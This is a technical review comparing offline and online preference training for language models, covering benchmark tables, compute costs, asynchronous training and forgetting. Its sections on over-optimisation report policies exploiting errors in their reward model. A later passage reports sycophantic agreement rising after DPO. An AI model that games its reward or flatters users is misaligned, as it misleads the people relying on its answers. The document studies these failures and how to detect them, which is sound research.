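On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GPM averaged 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an eight-billion-parameter model the lead was much smaller, 91.9% to 90.6%. These are GPM's results with the best of four vector sizes, though all four beat Bradley-Terry. RewardBench tests each pair of responses separately, and a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every pair right. So GPM's lead probably comes from vectors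 being easier to fit than scores, or from other differences in the design.

### Dropping Bradley-Terry or iterating

A direct test would compare a Nash method using a pairwise preference model with online DPO using an ordinary reward model, with both models fitted to the same human labels. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran this test, but each group varied one part of the comparison.

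Wu and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed the loss. All the methods below started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used PairRM to judge the policy's own responses. The starting model scored 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction. The company Snorkel trained the public model in the second row.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
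| Iterative DPO, Snorkel's model | not reported | not reported | 26.4% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

After one round, every method had gained about seven points, whether or not its loss assumed Bradley-Terry. SPPO then kept improving, while the researchers' own DPO and IPO runs got worse. IPO finished last even though, like SPPO, it doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. The two versions of iterative DPO differ by 4.1 points, about twice SPPO's lead over the better version.

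SPPO scored almost as well (28.3%) when it estimated win rates from only the two responses it trained on. Two responses can't form a preference cycle, so the ability to represent cycles can hardly explain the result. SPPO's separate targets for winning and losing responses are a more likely reason.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also makes the comparison less clear. It aims for the Nash policy because preferences may be cyclic, but Wu and colleagues point out that its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss in repeated rounds.

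Zhang and colleagues instead kept the algorithm fixed and changed the preference model. They used SPPO and their own variant, general preference optimisation (GPO), which replaces win rates with average log-odds. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a length-corrected win rate of 23.1%. The table shows AlpacaEval results after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Algorithm and size of preference model | Preference model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
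|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.0% | 42.1% | 2,136 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | GPM | 36.1% | 45.6% | 2,498 |
| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.2% | 44.2% | 2,151 |
| GPO, 2 billion | GPM | 37.7% | 48.3% | 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | GPM | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |
| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.4% | 38.6% | 1,969 |
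| GPO, 8 billion | GPM | 39.0% | 41.5% | 3,249 |

Across all three rounds, GPM had a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but a lower length-corrected win rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM correctly rewards comprehensive answers, which the correction then penalises. That may be partly true, but judges are known to favour long answers, so the raw figures are weak evidence of better writing. After length correction, three rounds of training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gained 17 to 19 points, and using GPM instead reduced that gain by one to five points.

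On the evidence so far, the gains therefore come from repeated training on the policy's own responses, and perhaps from better-behaved losses, but not from dropping Bradley-Terry. Online DPO with an ordinary reward model gained over 50 points on AlpacaEval in the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, whereas SPPO gained about 16 with the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two experiments used different prompts, and the reward model used with online DPO was about 20 times the size of PairRM, so the quality of the judge may explain much of the difference.

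AlpacaEval is also a poor test of a Nash policy, because it compares every model with the same fixed opponent. The Nash policy's advantage is that no opponent can beat it more than half the time. To test that, researchers would have to train new policies to beat the finished one and measure how often they win.

### Offline methods based on density ratios

In theory, Nash learning can use a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an analysis of a learner that chooses from a finite set of preference models, covering both offline and online data. A simpler offline approach uses no preference model.

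In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) train a policy on single responses labelled good or bad. They assume that a fraction α of the reference model's responses come from a distribution of good responses and the rest from a distribution of bad ones. They aim to make the policy match the good distribution. The method does not model how people choose between two responses, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

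An earlier method, direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), estimates the ratio of the bad distribution to the good one. That ratio becomes enormous for a response that is almost never good, which makes training unstable. The new method, RDRO, estimates the ratio of the good distribution to the reference model instead. Good responses make up a fraction α of the reference model's output, so this ratio can't exceed 1/α. If ρ is the policy's log-ratio, the losses are

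(1 + α) log(1 + e^ρ) − ρ for a good response

(1 − α) log(1 + e^ρ) for a bad one

RDRO's loss for a good response is lowest when the policy generates it 1/α times as often as the reference model does, which is twice as often when α = 0.5. Each response has its own loss, so RDRO, unlike DPO, directly penalises a fall in the probability of good responses.

Matching the good responses is a modest goal, though. Suppose the labels come from comparing pairs of the reference model's responses and marking each winner as good. A response that the reference model writes 2% of the time will then make up at most 4% of the good responses, even if it wins every comparison. A response's label also depends on what it was compared with, so the choice of pairs still matters even though the method doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula.

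Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, giving DPO the original pairs and RDRO the same responses with separate labels.

| Starting model | RDRO | DDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 8.8% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 12.7% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 17.1% | 17.3% | 16.0% |

DPO did better with both Qwen models and worse with both Llama models. RDRO's advantage over DDRO was clearer on a dataset with only one labelled response per prompt, where it scored 17.3% to DDRO's 15.7% with the largest model. DPO can't use such data, which may be a better reason to choose RDRO than any failure of the Bradley-Terry model. RDRO also makes a doubtful assumption. It uses the same α for every prompt, but a real model answers easy prompts well far more often than hard ones.

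## Costs and failures of the online loop, and how current recipes mix the two

Online training uses a lot of GPU time, mainly because the policy has to generate its own training data. DPO processes all the tokens of a finished response in a single pass, but a policy generates a response one token at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

### Generation, memory and tuning

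*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of fully open models from the research institute Ai2. During reinforcement learning, the family's reasoning models generate more than 10,000 tokens per response on average, with a limit of 32,000. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used 20 GPU nodes to generate responses and eight to train on them, and the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting. In one representative run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125.

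Ai2 estimates that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7-billion-parameter model and five times as much for the larger one. The second figure looks too low, because eight training nodes that are busy a quarter of the time do the work of two, which would make the ratio ten.

Online methods can also use more memory. PPO can need four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the value function and the reward model. DPO needs only the first two, and developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. GRPO has no value function, and a verifier can replace the reward model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed no reward model after the switch to GRPO. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also removed the KL penalty, so reinforcement learning no longer needed a reference model either.

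A language model acting as judge can be larger than the policy it judges. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes online DPO for two open models from Swiss public institutions. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored the responses of the 8-billion-parameter policy, and eight of the 24 nodes only ran the judge. The policy wrote 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million in total. The run finished in under 12 hours, as did the run for the 70-billion-parameter model on 144 nodes. At four GPUs per node, that is at most about 1,150 GPU-hours for the small model and 6,900 for the large one. Apertus limits these responses to 2,048 tokens, which helps explain why its runs took hours while Olmo's reasoning runs took days.

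Slow runs also allow less tuning. Ai2 tried five learning rates for DPO on its earlier 32-billion-parameter model. For reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, testing every dataset and algorithm would have taken too much compute, so the 32-billion-parameter model reused the data mixture chosen for the smaller one. Limited tuning is a problem because PPO's results can depend heavily on its settings, as the programming experiments showed.

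When the policy is an agent that searches the web, every rollout (one complete attempt at a task) also uses paid services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent and spent about $350 on search fees in 50 training steps. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and bursts of searches risked hitting the provider's rate limits.

### What asynchronous training saves

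In synchronous training, the policy writes a batch of responses, training begins when the last one is complete, and generation of the next batch waits for the new weights. One long response can therefore delay the whole loop. Olmo's responses averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement, so waiting for a 32,000-token response would waste up to 54% of the generation compute. *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash training system, points out that extra GPUs barely help because they don't speed up the longest responses much.

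Asynchronous training generates and trains at the same time. With Olmo's timings, overlapping the two would by itself shorten a step only from 1,125 seconds to 1,000. Keeping the generating GPUs busy saves much more. Ai2 measured generation speed as it added three improvements to its old system:

| System | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Original | 881 |
| Starts a new response whenever one finishes | 975 |
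| Also has better threading | 1,358 |
| Also updates weights without stopping generation | 2,949 |

The newer system reproduced a 15-day run of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in six days, with similar performance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that asynchronous training could also make it easier to spread a run over several datacentres, because the machines can exchange weights less often.

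The drawback is that some responses come from an older version of the policy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids this by training on responses as they arrive but updating the generators' weights only between iterations. Most systems allow some staleness and correct for it. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a training system from Meta, found a negligible difference from fully on-policy training with such corrections.

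A common correction multiplies the training signal by an importance weight, which is the probability of the text under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the policy has changed a lot, a few responses can get enormous weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls when this happens. If seven responses have a weight of 0.5 and an eighth has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only about 1.8. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and adds a variance-reducing baseline. In its experiments, training stayed stable even when responses were 128 steps old.

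Without corrections, how stale the generating copy can be depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, refreshed that copy every S steps and found that the largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. If a rate of 0.000001 is just stable with a refresh every 8 steps, the rate must fall to about 0.00000025 with a refresh every 32 steps.

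In unstable runs, the number of steps before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate may therefore only double the time to collapse, and a rising reward doesn't prove a run is stable. The main experiments used models of one and three billion parameters, so the thresholds may not apply to larger ones.

### Over-optimisation with a reward model

An online policy can also fail by learning to exploit its reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with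 the highest proxy score.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- PPO: d × (a − b log d)
- best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Under the PPO formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting level at about 148.

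Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delays the peak and makes it higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing very different algorithms, though it is useful for comparing runs of the same one.

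A verifier is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but a policy can still specialise too narrowly. When Ai2 trained an Olmo 3 model only to follow instructions that can be checked precisely, its score on that skill rose while its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented this, and the mixed run matched or beat the specialised runs on the benchmarks even though it got less training reward in each domain. In Ai2's experience, removing the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation.

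### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar loss that stops widening the gap on a pair once it reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of β for each loss.

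Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a weak KL constraint, the largest model performed best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. With IPO, the KL divergence grew less and there was less over-optimisation. The PPO formula above also fitted these win rates, although another simple curve fitted about as well.

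The proposed explanation is again that the preference pairs don't constrain other responses. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair. Overfitting to the pairs could also contribute. Stopping early helps, whatever the cause. Ai2 also found this when training Olmo 3 with DPO, so it treats the number of preference pairs as a setting to tune.

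### Detecting each failure

In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Training metrics were also of little use as a warning in Tang and colleagues' simulation.

The probability of the winning responses is also hard to interpret. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Their average log-ratio is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. In the Reddit experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell, then later got worse.

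Response length is a useful warning sign, but penalising it changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence without preventing the eventual decline in win rate. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, which suggests that weak models rely more on simple features.

| Failure | What the training metrics show | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Online policy exploits its reward model | Reward rises, often along with length and KL divergence | Have an independent judge compare checkpoints |
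| DPO over-optimises | Loss may keep improving | Have a judge compare checkpoints within the first pass, and measure KL divergence on new samples |
| DPO shifts probability to bad responses | Winners become less likely, as they can in a good run | Read new responses and test specific behaviour, such as refusals |
| Policy specialises too narrowly | Reward rises on the training task | Test other skills |
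| Stale responses destabilise training | Reward rises, then suddenly collapses | Track the effective sample size and test settings over the full length of the run |

Online training already generates responses, so measuring their length and KL divergence takes little extra compute. A DPO run has to generate responses just for these checks. Skipping them saves money, but failures that don't show up in DPO's loss then go unnoticed.

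### Forgetting earlier abilities

Online training may preserve more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks as well as the new task. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier ability, even without an explicit KL penalty.

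They attribute this to training on a model's own responses, which favours solutions close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% A and 25% B, with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. Supervised training on an answer key written entirely in style B also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

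Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples in this way gives the smallest KL divergence of any policy that is always correct. They extend this result to policy-gradient training under conditions that real language models don't strictly meet.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise this divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Offline data that stay close to the model can therefore protect against forgetting as well as online training does, or better.

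Most of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning, not offline preference optimisation. One experiment on science questions included the offline preference method SimPO, which caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple online method that trained only on correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. This suggests that the source of the responses mattered more than whether training included bad examples. However, SimPO's losing responses came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting DPO would cause with pairs written by the policy itself.

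Online training can still damage earlier abilities. In the Meta experiments, maths accuracy fell after chat training. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.7% to 14.1%. The 32-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7% to 59.8%, while its maths results improved greatly. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same task, but developers still need to test or train the skills they want to keep.

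#### Less variety and more agreement

Both offline and online training can make a model's writing less varied. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. In one family of public models, the branching factor fell from 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO. The drop was smaller with iterative DPO. Each method is represented by a single released model, so the small differences between methods could have other causes.

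Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo the effects of an offline stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs in which a strong model always wrote the winner and a weak one the loser had a larger effect than pairs chosen by an AI judge. Training with a verifier that checks maths answers does little to discourage flattery.

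### Recipes that combine offline and online stages

Developers usually combine offline and online training. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two complement each other because data from other sources can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't reliably produce on its own, and the model's own samples reveal the mistakes it actually makes.

| Model | Stages after supervised fine-tuning | Who wrote the offline pairs |
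|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B wrote the winners and Qwen3 0.6B the losers |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning | The same two models, plus a pool of models with an AI judge |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Reinforcement learning, online DPO, then training on a charter of principles | No offline pairs |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, then online DPO | A pool of models |
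| OffSeeker 8B | Offline DPO | Its own fine-tuned model |

Practice varies even within one institute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that Ai2 built the DPO pairs for the smaller OLMo 2 1B from that model's own responses. The researchers reused those pairs to train several other base models, so the responses no longer came from the model being trained.

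#### Removing a stage from Olmo 3

Ai2 tested the value of each stage by training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model with and without it. The average covers ten benchmarks, including the two shown separately, AIME 2025 (a maths competition) and IFEval (a test of precise instruction following).

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
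| With DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| With DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO and reinforcement learning each helped, and the combination had the best average. But these figures come from one evaluation run, so the 0.8-point difference between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone may be noise. The IFEval result is clearer, because reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement.

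The DPO result is surprising because Qwen models wrote every response in the pairs, and Tang and colleagues had found that offline training works poorly when both responses are far from what the starting model would write. Olmo's supervised fine-tuning had already used a lot of text from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, which may have made the Qwen3 responses more familiar.

The contrast between winner and loser also mattered. Supervised training on the winning responses alone lowered an earlier version's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2 concludes that the difference in quality within a pair matters most, but Pan and colleagues' experiments suggested that the quality of the winner does. Ai2 didn't vary these two factors separately here, so its result doesn't settle the disagreement.

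DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This fits the view that data from a stronger model can add abilities, which reinforcement learning then makes more reliable.

#### Online DPO at the end

Apertus reverses Olmo's order by putting reinforcement learning before preference training. Its preference stage raised the average on the developers' own benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The rate of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger model. These gains don't show which order is better, since Apertus and Olmo also differ in their base models, data and tests.

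The larger Apertus model was trained first with offline DPO on responses from many models, then with online DPO to correct its own responses. To save computation, the online stage generated eight responses per prompt instead of the 12 used for the smaller model. It also used a smaller judge than the offline stage, with one criterion instead of four. According to Xu and colleagues, the smaller judge matched or beat the larger one on external tests, so using it was probably not a serious compromise.

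### OffSeeker and the case for staying offline

OffSeeker uses no online training. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research trajectories, most of them written by proprietary models. Each trajectory is a complete record of an agent's reasoning, searches and answer. The fine-tuned agent then made several attempts at each new task, and an AI judge scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave them about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

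The table compares the result with agents trained by online reinforcement learning. All scores are percentages. WebSailor-v2 has 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
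| WebExplorer 8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor 32B, online | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | not reported | 53.3 | not reported |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, before online training | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | not reported | not reported |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, after online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | not reported | not reported |

OffSeeker beats WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained online, on three of the six benchmarks and loses on the other three, which is a good result for a model trained offline. But DPO added only 1 to 4 points, so OffSeeker had most of its ability before preference training. Online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 7 to 16 points. The two models and their data differ, so this comparison can't show how much online training would have added to OffSeeker, but it does weaken the suggestion that research agents have little to gain from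 online training.

The reported API cost of zero covers only training, and agents still had to search the web to create the data. The new tasks needed an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 trajectories at that rate would involve about 370,000 calls. If all were searches, they would cost about $370 at the paper's price of $1 per thousand, which is similar to the cost of the short GRPO run. This estimate excludes failed attempts, the DPO trajectories and the fees for proprietary models. The saving comes from reuse, since other developers can train on the published data without repeating the searches.

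### Choosing between offline and online training

The best training method to start with often depends on how far the data is from the model's own outputs. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), two small models scored 0% on a tool-use benchmark when researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning before offline preference training, because none of their outputs had a valid format. GRPO would also struggle with these models because every attempt would fail. Demonstrations from a stronger model are the better first step. The policy's own samples become more useful once it produces both good and bad responses.

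The next most important factor is the quality of the scorer. The case for online training is strong when a reliable verifier is available, because the policy can optimise against it for a long time with little risk of exploiting its errors. A reward model fitted to a few thousand noisy labels supports much less optimisation. In the label-flipping experiment, offline DPO was safer when the labels were close to random. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that developers who want to optimise further should improve the reward model rather than rely on the KL penalty.

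Online training can make sense even when human labels are expensive. A reward model can make further use of old labels, and in Google DeepMind's simulation, collecting new ones as the policy changed reduced the number needed about tenfold. Offline DPO is more attractive when a suitable labelled dataset already exists, or when nobody can collect labels during training.

Slow, expensive rollouts are a stronger reason to stay offline. Generating millions of short chat responses is affordable, but a research agent may need many minutes and paid searches for each attempt. Semi-online training reduces synchronisation overhead, but not the number of responses the policy has to generate. Reusing trajectories reduces that number, although they become less representative as the policy changes. For research agents, a sensible plan is to do most of the training on stored trajectories and save live rollouts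 for a short final stage, on tasks where the agent succeeds only some of the time.
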